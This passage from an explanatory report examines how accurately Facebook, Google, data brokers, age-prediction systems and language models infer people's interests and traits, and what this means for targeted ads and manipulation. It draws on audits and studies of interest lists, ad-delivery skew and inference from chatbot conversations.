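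If 27% of entries are strong interests, a Facebook list of 524 entries would contain about 140 strong interests and about 380 weak or false ones. Facebook therefore covers many of a person's real interests because its lists are long. The study cannot show how much better than chance the entries were, because participants rated only interests from their own lists. To measure the base rate, participants would also have had to rate interests from other people's lists.

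Some entries in the longest lists are correct but useless because they apply to almost everyone. In the 2022 study, Google listed "Shopping" for 97% of participants and "Restaurants" for 95%. A label given to 97% of people can have a lift of at most 1.03, even if it is always right. By contrast, Google listed an interest in long-distance buses for only one participant.

The four companies also described the same person differently. To compare them, Bashir and colleagues sorted the interests into 465 categories, such as music or sport. For most pairs of companies, one company's list for a typical person contained a quarter or less of the categories on the other's. Facebook's list, however, contained 59% to 76% of the categories on each of the other lists. Length alone could explain much of Facebook's overlap, because a list that covered half of all categories would contain about half of any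 other list by chance. Two short lists can overlap little and both be right, since people have many interests, but an advertiser who moves from one company to another would be working from a different profile of the same person.

One result suggests that advertisers reach people better than the lists imply. Of the ads participants remembered seeing for their listed interests, 49% matched a strong interest, while 27% of the listed interests were strong ones. Advertisers or platforms may identify real interests by watching who responds, or people may simply remember relevant ads better. Bashir and colleagues could not separate these two explanations.

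### How wrong interests get onto the list

To see what makes Facebook add an interest to a user's profile, Aafaq Sabir and two colleagues at North Carolina State University opened 14 new accounts and controlled everything each account did. The accounts had no history, so any interest Facebook added had to come from the researchers' actions. According to NC State's *New Study Reveals Why Facebook Ads Can Miss Target* (2022), scrolling through a page was enough for Facebook to add its subject as an interest. The researchers judged 33% of the resulting interests inaccurate or irrelevant. Test accounts have no real tastes, so this figure depends on the researchers' view of which interests fit each account's behaviour. They then asked 146 real users about their own lists, and these users rejected 29% of the interests, which makes the first figure more believable.

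The researchers also concluded that Facebook did not seem to take the context of an activity into account. Sabir gives the example of someone who posts about how much they dislike green cheese and starts getting ads for it. A hostile comment and an enthusiastic one may therefore lead to the same label. A manipulative message that flatters a person's supposed enthusiasm could then annoy them if they hold the opposite view.

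Google makes similar mistakes. In May 2022, Farke and Golla asked 133 Google users to look at the interests Google had listed for them, a median of 180 per person. Sixty-five rated their list moderately or extremely accurate and only three rated it not at all accurate, but 54 said that some entries were wrong. Some blamed searches they had made only once or for somebody else, and one person had never looked at two of the listed subjects, anime and bread makers.

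Google's labels are also rather general. Before showing people their lists, Farke and Golla asked them to guess which interests Google would infer from some of their past searches, videos and map lookups. Typically, only five of a person's 21 guesses appeared on Google's list. People often guessed something specific, such as a sports team, where Google had the broad category "sports". Many became less worried about Google's data collection after seeing the list, partly because it seemed generic. Farke and Golla warn that being less worried may be a mistake, since an advertiser can combine many generic labels into a detailed picture.

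In the data that Bashir and colleagues collected, a typical person's last 100 days of browsing could account for less than 9% of the categories on their Facebook, BlueKai or eXelate list. Browsing and searches together could account for 45% of those on their Google list. The rest may come from older activity, phone use or data bought from others, and a user who wants to correct a list has no simple way to find out where a category came from.

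The visible lists also contain few of the traits a manipulator would most want to know. Reitinger and colleagues used their own software to guess people's interests from the pages they visited, and on average 9% of the interests it guessed for a person were in sensitive categories. Only 3% of the interests on Google's list were, although Google had tracking code on websites in every sensitive category. Google may avoid classifying people this way, or it may do so without showing them. Bashir and colleagues cite two earlier audits which suggested that Google inferred sensitive traits and let advertisers use them for targeting, but left them off the page users see.

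### Ratings of the list as a whole

The largest survey of Facebook's lists gives a more favourable picture. In September 2018, the Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of 963 American Facebook users to open their ad preferences page (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019, *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*). Facebook had listed categories for 88% of them. Of all users, 59% called the list accurate, though most of these said "somewhat", and 27% called it inaccurate. Three quarters had not known that the list existed.

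These answers are compatible with the much lower 27% that Bashir and colleagues report, because the questions differed. Someone might well call a list somewhat accurate if fifty of its interests fit and a hundred do not. Ratings of single entries are more useful for judging targeting, since an advertiser buys one label at a time. Users at North Carolina State accepted about 70% of their entries, well above the 27%, probably because they counted mild interests as well as strong ones. The newest of these audits of Facebook's interests is that 2022 study, so nobody outside the company can say how accurate its lists are now.

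### Political and ethnic labels

Hitlin and colleagues also asked about politics, where a wrong label could matter more than it would for a hobby. Facebook had given 51% of users a political label, and 73% of these people said it described them very or somewhat accurately, so only about 37% of all users had a label they agreed with. Facebook divided the labelled users fairly evenly between liberals, moderates and conservatives, so random labels would have matched about a third of them exactly. The real labels were probably much more accurate than that, though "somewhat accurate" is a lenient test.

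Facebook's political labels were least accurate for moderates. Of the people who called themselves moderate, 36% rejected the label Facebook gave them, compared with 20% of liberals and 25% of conservatives. A campaign that used these labels to find persuadable voters in the middle would have been relying on them for the group they described least accurately.

Facebook did not ask users for their race, but until some time before 2022 it let advertisers target people by "ethnic affinity", later renamed "multicultural affinity", which it inferred from what people liked, posted and clicked on. In August 2017, Matthew, Miller and Tucker tested these labels by buying ads for a US government careers page (*Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, 2024). They showed identical ads to people in their twenties whom Facebook had labelled as having African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity,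 and to people with none of these labels. Across 192 regional media markets, each set of ads reached more people where more members of the matching group lived, so the labels did carry information about ethnicity.

In 2019 Matthew and colleagues used a Facebook tool for advertisers to find pages that were unusually popular with the labelled users. The tool gave each page an affinity score, which is how many times as popular the page was in one group as among all users. WaveBuilder, a brand of hair products for a style worn mainly by Black men, scored 212 among young men with the African American affinity label. Other high-scoring pages, such as a sports shop and a brand of soap, were harder to explain. A rule that removed only the obvious stand-ins for race would miss these pages.

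Only a minority of a group's members liked the pages that set it apart most sharply. When Matthew and colleagues raised the minimum score for pages from 50 to 500, the audience of the largest qualifying page fell from about 10,000 to 3,000 people. A company that looks for distinctive behaviour will therefore find the group members with the most distinctive tastes and miss many others.

In states where slavery was legal in 1861, Facebook's audience with African American affinity was 34% larger than the Black population of the same age in the census. In other states it was 88% as large, though this figure counts as zero any audience too small for Facebook to report. Matthew and colleagues argue that Black people are easier to identify where they form a larger share of the population, because there they are more likely to share interests that set them apart online.

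Better identification cannot be the whole explanation, however, because an audience larger than the population it represents must include other people. If Facebook counted 134 people for every 100 Black residents, at least 34 of the 134, or a quarter, were not Black, unless the count contained many duplicate accounts. In the Pew survey, 39% of the people with an affinity label said they did not belong to the group. Of those labelled, 37% also said they had no strong affinity with it, so many labels appear wrong even if Facebook was measuring interest in a culture rather than membership.

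Even so, the label for African American affinity probably had a high lift. Black people made up about 14% of Americans in their twenties, so if the label was right 57% of the time, the average for all the affinity labels in the Pew survey, its lift was about four. Facebook has since withdrawn the option, so outsiders can no longer test whether Facebook infers ethnicity or how well.

### Guessing who is under 18

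The audits of Google's age labels covered only adults, so they could not show how often the company mistakes a child for an adult. Several platforms have since begun to estimate from behaviour whether a user is a child. YouTube began applying its model to a small set of American users in 2025, and also uses it in countries including Australia, Brazil and the United Kingdom. It applies the model whatever birth date the account holder gave, and gives anyone it judges to be under 18 the protections for teenagers. OpenAI announced a similar system for ChatGPT in *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026). Meta, TikTok, Reddit and Roblox also estimate age from behaviour, according to *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026).

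The companies disclose only some of the signals they use to estimate users' ages. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, OpenAI looks at the times of day when someone uses ChatGPT, the age of the account and the age the user stated. TikTok looks for clues such as references to an upcoming birthday. YouTube told users that watching Minecraft or anime videos would not be enough to mark them as minors, because its model weighs many signals.

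There is little independent research on how often these systems are wrong. A January 2026 review by Rescorla and colleagues rated the accuracy of behavioural age estimation as "Unknown". To learn more, evaluators would need access to platforms' data and algorithms, or permission to audit the platforms' own tests. The method is inherently prone to error on new accounts, because a platform needs to see some activity before it can guess a user's age. YouTube treats new users who say they are adults as adults until their behaviour suggests otherwise, and a teenager can start again with a new account.

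A single accuracy figure would not be enough anyway, as Eric Rescorla explains in *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork. A system can wrongly accept a minor as an adult or wrongly reject an adult as a minor, and a stricter threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many accounts belong to minors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts do, and a model catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the adults. Of the 125 accounts it flags, 45, or 36%, belong to adults. If only 20 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, the same model would flag 16 minors and 49 adults, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

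Published error rates for systems that estimate age from a photograph of a face give some idea of how hard it is to estimate age. Typical systems are off by one to two years on average. Companies usually allow for this by accepting only people who look at least two to five years over the age limit, so they turn away many young adults. Estimates based on viewing habits or hours of use could be more or less precise.

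Rules that limit how often platforms mistake teenagers for adults are likely to make platforms mistake more adults for teenagers. New York's proposed regulations would let services misclassify at most 15% of 17-year-olds and 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds as adults. To stay under such limits, a platform will require less evidence before treating a doubtful account as a teenager's.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom OpenAI had placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT. OpenAI lets them prove their age. It also updates its predictions over time, so an account it once treated as an adult's can later lose that status. Other errors could come from shared accounts. Android Authority quotes a YouTube user who lets young relatives watch shows on the account and does not want to hand over an ID. Shared devices cause the same problem for brokers.

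Such reports cannot show how common the errors are. They come almost entirely from adults who were mistaken for minors and lost access to part of a service, because a 15-year-old whom the platform takes for an adult has no reason to complain.

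## How ad delivery finds people without naming their traits

The interest lists that Google and Facebook show their users contain many mistakes, but advertisers can reach likely customers without them by letting the platform's ad delivery optimisation choose the audience. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published a good deal about how its system works, and outside researchers have studied who sees the ads.

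### From an ad to its audience

Meta's developer guide *Bidding* describes how an advertiser uploads an ad and chooses a bid strategy, a budget and an optimisation goal, which is the response the advertiser wants, such as a click or a purchase. The advertiser does not have to describe the audience. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) describes a Meta tool, Advantage+ audience, that looks for likely customers without a list of ages or interests. The tool uses people's past purchases and browsing, and the reactions of other users whom Meta's algorithm treats as similar.

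When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, Meta has tens of millions of ads to choose from. A system named Andromeda first reduces these to a few thousand, according to MediaPost's *Meta Discloses 'Andromeda' Ad Retrieval*. Larger models then estimate how likely the person is to respond to each remaining ad. According to an August 2026 post on Meta's engineering blog, the company trains the central model behind these estimates on the content of ads and on records of what users did, including their location and activity histories, some of them tens of thousands of entries long.

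An auction then decides which ad appears. Meta combines the advertiser's bid, the predicted response and the quality of the ad into one score, as The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* explains, so the highest bidder does not always win. Suppose a shoe shop bids $20 for each sale and an online casino bids $50 for each new customer, and that the score is simply the bid multiplied by the chance of success. For a member of a running club, the system predicts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shoe sale and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a new casino customer. The shoe ad is worth 2 cents and the casino ad 0.5 cents, so the shoe ad appears. For someone who watches poker clips late at night, the two chances are reversed, so the casino ad is worth 5 cents, the shoe ad is worth 0.2 cents, and the casino ad appears.

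Whatever the person does next, even scrolling past the ad, becomes data for later predictions. If the poker fan opens a casino account, the system will predict a slightly higher chance that people with similar histories will do the same. In a March post, Meta (2026) described plans to speed this up by updating its models almost instantly as new responses come in.

### Why wrong labels say little about its reach

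In this example, nobody has to label the poker fan as a gambler, or as lonely or in debt. The prediction depends on how closely the person's history resembles those of people who opened accounts. An entry for "bread makers" on their interest list could be wrong without affecting the prediction. Meta's August post does not mention the interest list among the model's inputs. If the list is one of them, a model trained on real responses would learn to give an unreliable input little weight.

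There is little public evidence of how accurate ad delivery is. Meta reports that a new ranking model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, raised clicks by 5% and purchases and other conversions by 3% among the users it targeted. Meta presumably compared it with its previous model, not with random delivery, so these figures don't measure how much better than chance delivery is.

The hit rate is probably very low. If 1% of viewers clicked on an ad before, a 5% improvement would raise that to 1.05%, and almost 99 out of 100 would still not click. The system can still work well for advertisers, because showing an ad to the wrong person costs very little. This is an extreme case of the high lift and low hit rate that make a pregnancy label useful to a pram shop.

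### Skew that no advertiser asked for

An ad may reach more men than women because women are more expensive to reach or fewer of them are online. To rule this out, auditors run two ads at the same time for the same audience, as *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) explains. One ad might offer a job done mostly by men and the other a job done mostly by women. Prices and time of day affect both ads equally, so if one reaches a larger share of men, the platform's algorithm is responsible.

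Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues used this method in 2019 and found that Facebook delivered job and housing ads unevenly by gender and race, even when the advertiser targeted all groups equally. These experiments are the best evidence that the algorithm can sort people in ways that track a trait the advertiser never selected. The US Department of Justice later sued Meta, which agreed in a 2022 settlement to even out the delivery of ads for housing, jobs and credit.

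### When users ask to see less

Facebook lets users mark an ad topic "See less" and promises them fewer ads about it. In early 2024, Castleman and Korolova tested this setting with 201 Facebook users. They assigned each person either parenting or body weight control, topics that can distress people who have lost a pregnancy or had an eating disorder. They then asked a randomly chosen half to mark their topic "See less". Participants sent in 3,868 ads from their feeds over three rounds, about a week apart.

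Many people had no ads on their topic at the start. Castleman and Korolova asked them to visit websites such as Pampers and WeightWatchers, which report visits to Meta. The table shows the share of ads on each topic, counting loosely related ads as half.

| | Before | A week after marking |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, not marked | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
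| Weight control, not marked | 2.9% | 16.1% |

For both topics, people who used the control ended up with fewer related ads than those who did not, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Only 74 people marked a topic, and nobody sent in more than 22 ads, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the control did not stop the ads. The share of weight-control ads tripled among people who had asked to see fewer of them, probably because of the website visits.

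Among people who opted out of parenting ads, the share of parenting ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45 and fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else. This difference passes only a lenient statistical test after correcting for the number of comparisons, and Castleman and Korolova found no such difference for weight control ads. If it is real, the most likely explanation is that Meta's system kept predicting that women of this age would respond to parenting ads, even after they opted out.

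Facebook also attaches a "Why am I seeing this ad?" panel to each ad. Castleman and Korolova found that 67% of the panels on ads for local services, such as homes for sale in a particular town, listed only general facts such as age, gender, language and being in the United States. 17% mentioned an interest and 16% an online activity. Most of the ads on parenting and weight control in the last round also had only general explanations.

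The panels mainly list what the advertiser chose, so they contain almost nothing when the advertiser leaves the choice to Advantage+. Castleman and Korolova suspect that this is why users saw general explanations, though the researchers could not see which ads used the tool. Users could not tell from these explanations why the system had predicted they would respond, and so did not know which setting to change.

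### Who saw the gambling ads

*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025), an Australian study, is the largest outside study of the ads people actually see. It used data from volunteers who had installed a browser plugin that recorded the ads in their Facebook feeds between 2021 and 2023. The volunteers also reported their own traits. The study covered 435,314 ads shown to 891 people, excluding people with very little data. Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the ads into 45 product categories, and human reviewers agreed with 97% of its choices in a check of 100 ads.

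The researchers then compared what share of each group's ads were for gambling, adjusting for gender, age, income, education, employment and party preference. A rate ratio of 2 means that one group's adjusted share was twice another's.

| Group | Compared with | Rate ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 2.25 | 1.63 to 3.10 |
| Left school before year 12, the final year | Bachelor's degree | 2.48 | 1.28 to 4.80 |
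| Unemployed and looking for work | Full-time workers | 2.89 | 1.32 to 6.33 |
| Unemployed and not looking | Full-time workers | 2.02 | 1.02 to 3.97 |

Several middle- and lower-income groups also saw gambling ads at about twice the rate of the highest earners. The result for men is the most certain. The other ranges are so wide because the sample contained only 34 people looking for work, 41 who were unemployed and not looking, and 45 who had left school early.

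Alcohol ads also went more often to men, with a ratio of 2.19, but not to unemployed people or those with less schooling, so poorer people were not seeing more ads for every kind of risky product.

Chen and colleagues could not tell what caused the pattern. Gambling companies may have targeted these groups, Facebook's system may have found them by predicting clicks, or both. The paired-ad experiments show that the algorithm alone can produce a skew, but nobody has run such a test on these gambling ads. The data also do not show how many people who saw the ads had a gambling problem.

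Whatever the cause, a skew of this size would not let a gambling company identify unemployed people, because most people who saw gambling ads had jobs or had retired. People looking for work saw an average of 1.40 gambling ads a week, compared with 0.38 for full-time workers, but there were far more full-time workers (359). If both groups were equally active, the full-time workers would have seen about 136 gambling ads a week in total and the people looking for work about 48.

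### Guessing a person's traits from their ads

If ads follow people's traits, someone who can see a person's ads might be able to infer those traits. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash written descriptions of the three to 50 ads from a single browsing session and asked it to guess six traits. It got gender right in 59.1% of 63,864 sessions. They compare this with the 50% expected from random guessing.

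However, men made up 62% of the sample, or 64% excluding the few people who gave another answer or none. Always guessing "man" would therefore have been right more often than the model, unless the men contributed unusually few sessions. The ads did contain some information about gender, because the model correctly identified many women, whom a constant guess of "man" would miss. On macro F1, which averages the scores for the two genders and so penalises one-sided guessing, the model scored 59%, compared with about 39% for always guessing "man".

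The model did better when it combined all the sessions from one person. For these results, Chen and colleagues used a tougher baseline, which always guessed the most common answer in the Australian census or, for party preference, in an election survey. But their volunteers were very unlike the general population. The census has slightly more women than men, so the baseline always guessed "woman" and was right for only 36% of this mostly male sample. For party preference, it always guessed the Liberal–National coalition, which only 28 of the 891 volunteers preferred. The last column below, calculated from the study's participant counts, shows how often always guessing the most common answer in the sample itself would be right.

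| Trait | Language model | Census or election baseline | Commonest answer in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 36% | 64% |
| Age, in seven bands | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Education, in three levels | 45% | 22% | 42% |
| Employment, in three groups | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Party preference | 40% | 3% | 37% |
| Income, in twelve bands | 9% | 9% | 16% |

The model's clearest success was with age, where it put 81% of people in the right band or the one next to it. For education and party preference, most of the apparent gain comes from the unsuitable baseline, and for income the model did worse than always guessing the most common answer. The last column is the better test of how much the ads reveal, even though a real attacker would not know the make-up of the sample in advance.

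Newer models infer more from the same ads. On a sample of 100 sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash got gender right 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75% and GPT-5 76%. Six human judges, who looked at the ad images themselves, averaged 74%. With only 100 sessions, these figures could be off by eight or nine points, but the gap between the older model and the newer ones is larger. All of these models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

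Chen and colleagues warn that a browser extension, such as a coupon finder, could collect the ads people see and use them to profile those people in this way. The attacker would first have to get the extension onto people's computers. Once there, it could probably also read other pages they visit, so ads would be only one of several sources of data. But app stores may be less suspicious of an extension that reads ads than of one that collects browsing histories.

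### Hidden advertising to teenagers

The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, but it defines an ad as content that somebody pays the platform to promote. If a cosmetics brand pays an influencer directly, the influencer's video is not an ad under this law. The platform still chooses who sees the video using its ordinary recommendation system, which also predicts what each viewer will like.

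In December 2025, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested how this affects teenagers on TikTok. They created pairs of automated accounts with the same assigned interest (beauty, fitness or gaming), one with a stated age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The accounts searched for videos on their topic for a day, then watched TikTok's main feed for an hour a day over ten days. They watched, liked and saved every video on their topic and skipped the rest. Because the researchers had assigned each account's interest, they knew it with more certainty than an audit of real people could provide.

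The six accounts received 7,095 videos, and a language model that can analyse images classified 1,346 as advertising. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with its ad-type labels about 90% of the time.

TikTok appeared to follow the law. The teenage accounts received 28 formal ads, compared with 515 for the adult accounts, and these 28 showed no consistent sign of following the accounts' interests. But the teenage accounts also received 223 undisclosed ads, which are videos that promote something without TikTok's label for paid content. Of these, 204 (91%) matched the account's interest. Other teenage accounts rarely saw promotional videos on the same topic. For example, 92% of the promotional videos shown to the beauty account were about beauty, compared with 6% of those shown to the fitness and gaming accounts.

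Promotional videos shown to teenagers, labelled or not, matched the account's interests far more closely than formal ads shown to adults did. The share of these videos on the account's own topic was 84 to 93 percentage points higher than for accounts with other interests. For formal ads shown to adults, the difference was 10 to 16 points. The law restricts this kind of formal ad targeting for minors.

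The feed picks nearly everything by interest, including promotional videos, so the result does not mean that TikTok sought out commercial videos for teenagers. Real teenagers have several interests and do not like every video on one topic, so their feeds would probably match their interests less closely. The sample was also small, with six accounts in one country.

TikTok had only the stated age of the 16-year-old beauty fan's account and a record of what it had watched, liked and searched for, yet it showed the account 129 undisclosed beauty ads in ten hours of viewing. Solarova and colleagues cite research linking appearance-related advertising to poor body image among teenage girls. Some of the girls who watch the most beauty content may well be the most worried about their looks, so TikTok can show them these ads without identifying that worry.

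### What an outside manipulator can use

The same process could bring a manipulator's ad to vulnerable people. A company selling a worthless debt-relief service would not need to know who was in debt. It could choose sign-ups as its goal, and the system would look for people who resemble those who had already signed up. If people in financial trouble signed up most often, they would see the ad most often. Gaps in brokers' records would not protect them, because the system would use their behaviour on the platform.

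However, the system optimises for responses that the platform can record, such as clicks, purchases and sign-ups. It cannot measure whether an ad has changed someone's mind. A political campaign that asks for clicks will probably reach many people who already agree with it. Castleman and Korolova cite an audit that linked Facebook's delivery of political ads to echo chambers. The system is therefore better suited to selling and fraud than to changing political opinions.

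An advertiser also cannot see the system's predictions about any individual or the reasons behind them. It receives totals, such as how many women saw the ad, or how many people in a certain region. It can upload several versions of an ad and let the platform choose who gets which, but it cannot write to someone about their divorce or their debts, because it does not know about either.

This barrier has a gap. Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues (2026) ran their own ads for *Reckless Designs and Broken Promises* and found that Meta showed them the names of most people who commented on or reacted to their ad, while TikTok showed them the names of those who commented. Their ad on Facebook and Instagram reached about 31,300 accounts, and they could see who was behind 22 of the 29 comments and reactions, so fewer than one account in a thousand was identifiable this way. The names revealed little,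 because the ad was aimed at all American adults and explained the privacy risk in its text. But if a company aims an ad at parents of small children or people with a certain household income, it can assume that those who react probably belong to that group. A reaction to an ad about debt could be revealing even if the company had chosen no audience.

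## What language models can infer about a person from writing and conversation

The company behind a chatbot may have a record of the divorces and debts that advertisers on Facebook cannot see, because people ask chatbots for advice about them. The broker knew which articles about depression the woman had read, but not that she read them because a close friend has it. If she asks a chatbot how to support a depressed friend, she gives the reason in words that a language model can process. Her later questions will probably come from the same account, so the company can link them to her without matching cookies or devices.

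*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) measured how much people tell a chatbot about themselves. It used the complete ChatGPT histories of paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, a total of 1.24 million messages. A language model classed 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. About a quarter of these concerned the person's job or education, 19% their lifestyle, 12% their mood or personality and 6% their money. Only 1.5% concerned the person's age and 0.3% their gender. Chats therefore contain many of the circumstances a manipulator would want to know, but people seldom state the labels that data brokers sell, such as age and gender, so a model has to infer those.

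### From Facebook Likes to Reddit posts

Researchers could predict traits from online behaviour long before chatbots. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Their model distinguished gay men from straight men in 88% of cases and Democrats from Republicans in 85%.

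The 88% is the chance that the model gives the higher score to the gay man when it compares one gay man with one straight man, not the hit rate, which is the share of flagged men who are gay. A model this good could, for example, flag 80% of gay men and 20% of straight men. Among 1,000 men of whom 40 are gay, it would flag 32 gay men and 192 straight men, which is a hit rate of 14% and a lift of 3.6.

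Kosinski and his colleagues needed thousands of people with known traits to train their model, but language models removed that requirement. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight traits, including age, income and location. In their example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Overall, GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of what human readers would have cost.

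That figure measures GPT-4's agreement with careful human readers on the traits those readers could work out. The researchers labelled the Reddit users' traits by reading their profiles, with the help of search engines and the names of the forums, and did not ask the users themselves. They kept only the 1,066 labels they were fairly sure of, about two of the eight traits per person.

The result is more modest when counted over all 520 people. The researchers were sure of the location of 232 people, and GPT-4's guess matched theirs for about 200, or 38% of the group. They were sure of the income of only 40 people, and GPT-4's guess matched theirs for 25, or 5% of the group. It may have guessed correctly for others too, but there were no answers to check those guesses against.

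Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through commercial software that removes names, places, dates and numbers. GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from 86%, so the software left many clues in the text, such as local expressions.

### Why invented people are easier to read

Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit data private to protect the people in it, so later researchers needed another test set. Many use SynthPAI, a set of more than 7,800 comments written by language models playing invented people, according to *SPARC* (2026), a study of speech transcripts. *GraphProfiler* (2026), a system that links each guess to the posts behind it, correctly inferred 86.7% of traits on SynthPAI and 84.6% on a set of real Reddit users. These figures, like the 85.5% from 2023, are hard to interpret without base rates.

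Invented people are also flawed test subjects because they are probably easier to profile than real people. A language model asked to write as a 60-year-old nurse will probably write what it expects such a nurse to say, and a second model with similar expectations can infer the age and job from the text. Real people are less typical and use chatbots for all sorts of tasks.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model list lasting facts about 47 real and 30 invented users, and paid three people to check 1,983 of these facts against the conversations. The checkers found fault with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real.

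More than half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. Another 16% treated details of a task as facts about the user. For example, a user who asked for a fictional cover letter was recorded as having five years of marketing experience. The checkers often disagreed, and they could judge only whether the conversation supported a fact, not whether it was true.

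Many of these errors are easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on the checkers' verdicts, used it to flag unsupported facts, and sent those facts back for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. A company could use the same method to make its profiles more accurate.

### Real ChatGPT histories with known ages

Zaman and Garimella's test on real users is the best, because their 1,057 volunteers had stated their own age, gender and country. The researchers first removed every message in which a model detected an explicit statement about the person, such as "As a single mother". Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model from 2024, then guessed the three traits from the remaining messages. The table gives its results, with base rates and lifts calculated from the number of volunteers in each group.

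| Group | Base rate | Hit rate | Lift | Share of the group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34% | 76% | 2.2 | 50% |
| Men | 66% | 79% | 1.2 | 89% |
| Age 18 to 24 | 37% | 60% | 1.6 | 69% |
| Age 25 to 34 | 40% | 53% | 1.3 | 51% |
| Age 35 to 44 | 18% | 36% | 2.1 | 35% |
| Age 45 and over | 6% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Brazil | 19% | 98% | 5.1 | 81% |
| India | 43% | 88% | 2.0 | 95% |
| Nigeria | 19% | 99% | 5.1 | 75% |
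| Pakistan | 18% | 98% | 5.5 | 53% |

Overall, the model was right about gender for 76% of people, compared with 66% for always guessing "man". It was right about age for 52%, compared with 40% for always guessing 25 to 34. It did much better on country, partly because many Brazilians write in Portuguese, but a chatbot company can usually tell a user's country from their IP address anyway.

For age, the language model's lifts are close to those of the brokers' labels in the 2016 tests. The comparison slightly understates the language model's accuracy, because 40% of the volunteers were aged 25 to 34. The highest possible lift for that group was therefore 2.5, compared with more than 5 for the brokers' label. The model also produced a guess for nearly everyone, unlike most brokers.

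A chatbot company would do better than this, since it can read the messages that Zaman and Garimella removed and can use a newer model. Nobody has published a comparable test with a leading 2026 model and the full text.

The errors followed stereotypes. In 600 of the model's written explanations, Zaman and Garimella found that it tended to treat technical questions as a sign that someone was a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of youth. It classed 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis abroad, often in the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A newer model might make fewer such mistakes, but a manipulator who relied on this one would have misjudged female programmers far more often than male ones.

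Stereotypes also make the model seem to infer gender faster than it does. For the typical user whose gender it eventually got right, it had settled on the answer after reading only 5% of their messages. But a model that assumed everyone was a man would be right for two thirds of these users without reading anything.

The volunteers were not typical either. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on histories from the same four countries and recruitment platform, notes that participants do small paid tasks online and that many are students. A model that tends to guess "young" will be more accurate for such a group than for the general public.

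For 212 of the Indian volunteers, Zaman and Garimella also compared ChatGPT conversations with Google searches and YouTube histories. Chats were the best source for age, education and voting preference, and searches were best for gender, religion and income, though the differences were mostly modest. Chatbot companies may therefore have learned little about basic traits that Google could not already have worked out. Chats add the reasons and worries that people write down, but none of these tests measured how well a model interprets them.

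### Personality and worries

People who fear personalised manipulation often worry that it will exploit personality, for example by finding anxious people and frightening them. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested whether language models could infer personality from 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Each person had also filled in a short questionnaire on the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits. The models inferred the questionnaire scores poorly. Longer extracts and instructions to reason step by step did not make the models more accurate on individual traits.

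Smaller studies that ask people to rate their own profiles have more favourable results. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) had 14 people rate traits and topics that a language model had inferred from their social media, and only 13 of the 252 ratings were below 4 out of 5. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki, 2026) asked 15 paying ChatGPT users in Japan to have GPT-5.2 describe them from their past chats. The users gave 72% of the inferences one of the top two marks on a six-point scale.

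These ratings are probably too high, because people readily accept vague descriptions of their character. GPT-5.2 declined to guess the gender of six of the 15 users and the place of origin of seven, but it described the personality and values of all 15, so it guessed most often about the traits where mistakes are hardest to spot. A fairer test would also have shown each person a stranger's profile and compared the ratings.

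A manipulator may not need a personality score, however, if someone has already written that they are terrified of losing their job. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in its most extreme case, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes, including clinical ones, from a single conversation. People who talk to a chatbot about their mental health are also the people a manipulator could hurt most.

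### What a chatbot keeps about its user

A chatbot forms an estimate of who its user is even if nobody asks it to. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Yida Chen and colleagues, examined this in an open model, Llama 2 Chat. A language model turns the conversation it reads into long lists of numbers. The researchers trained simple classifiers on these numbers and could read off the model's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and social class. When they changed the numbers to represent a different kind of user, the model's answers changed too.

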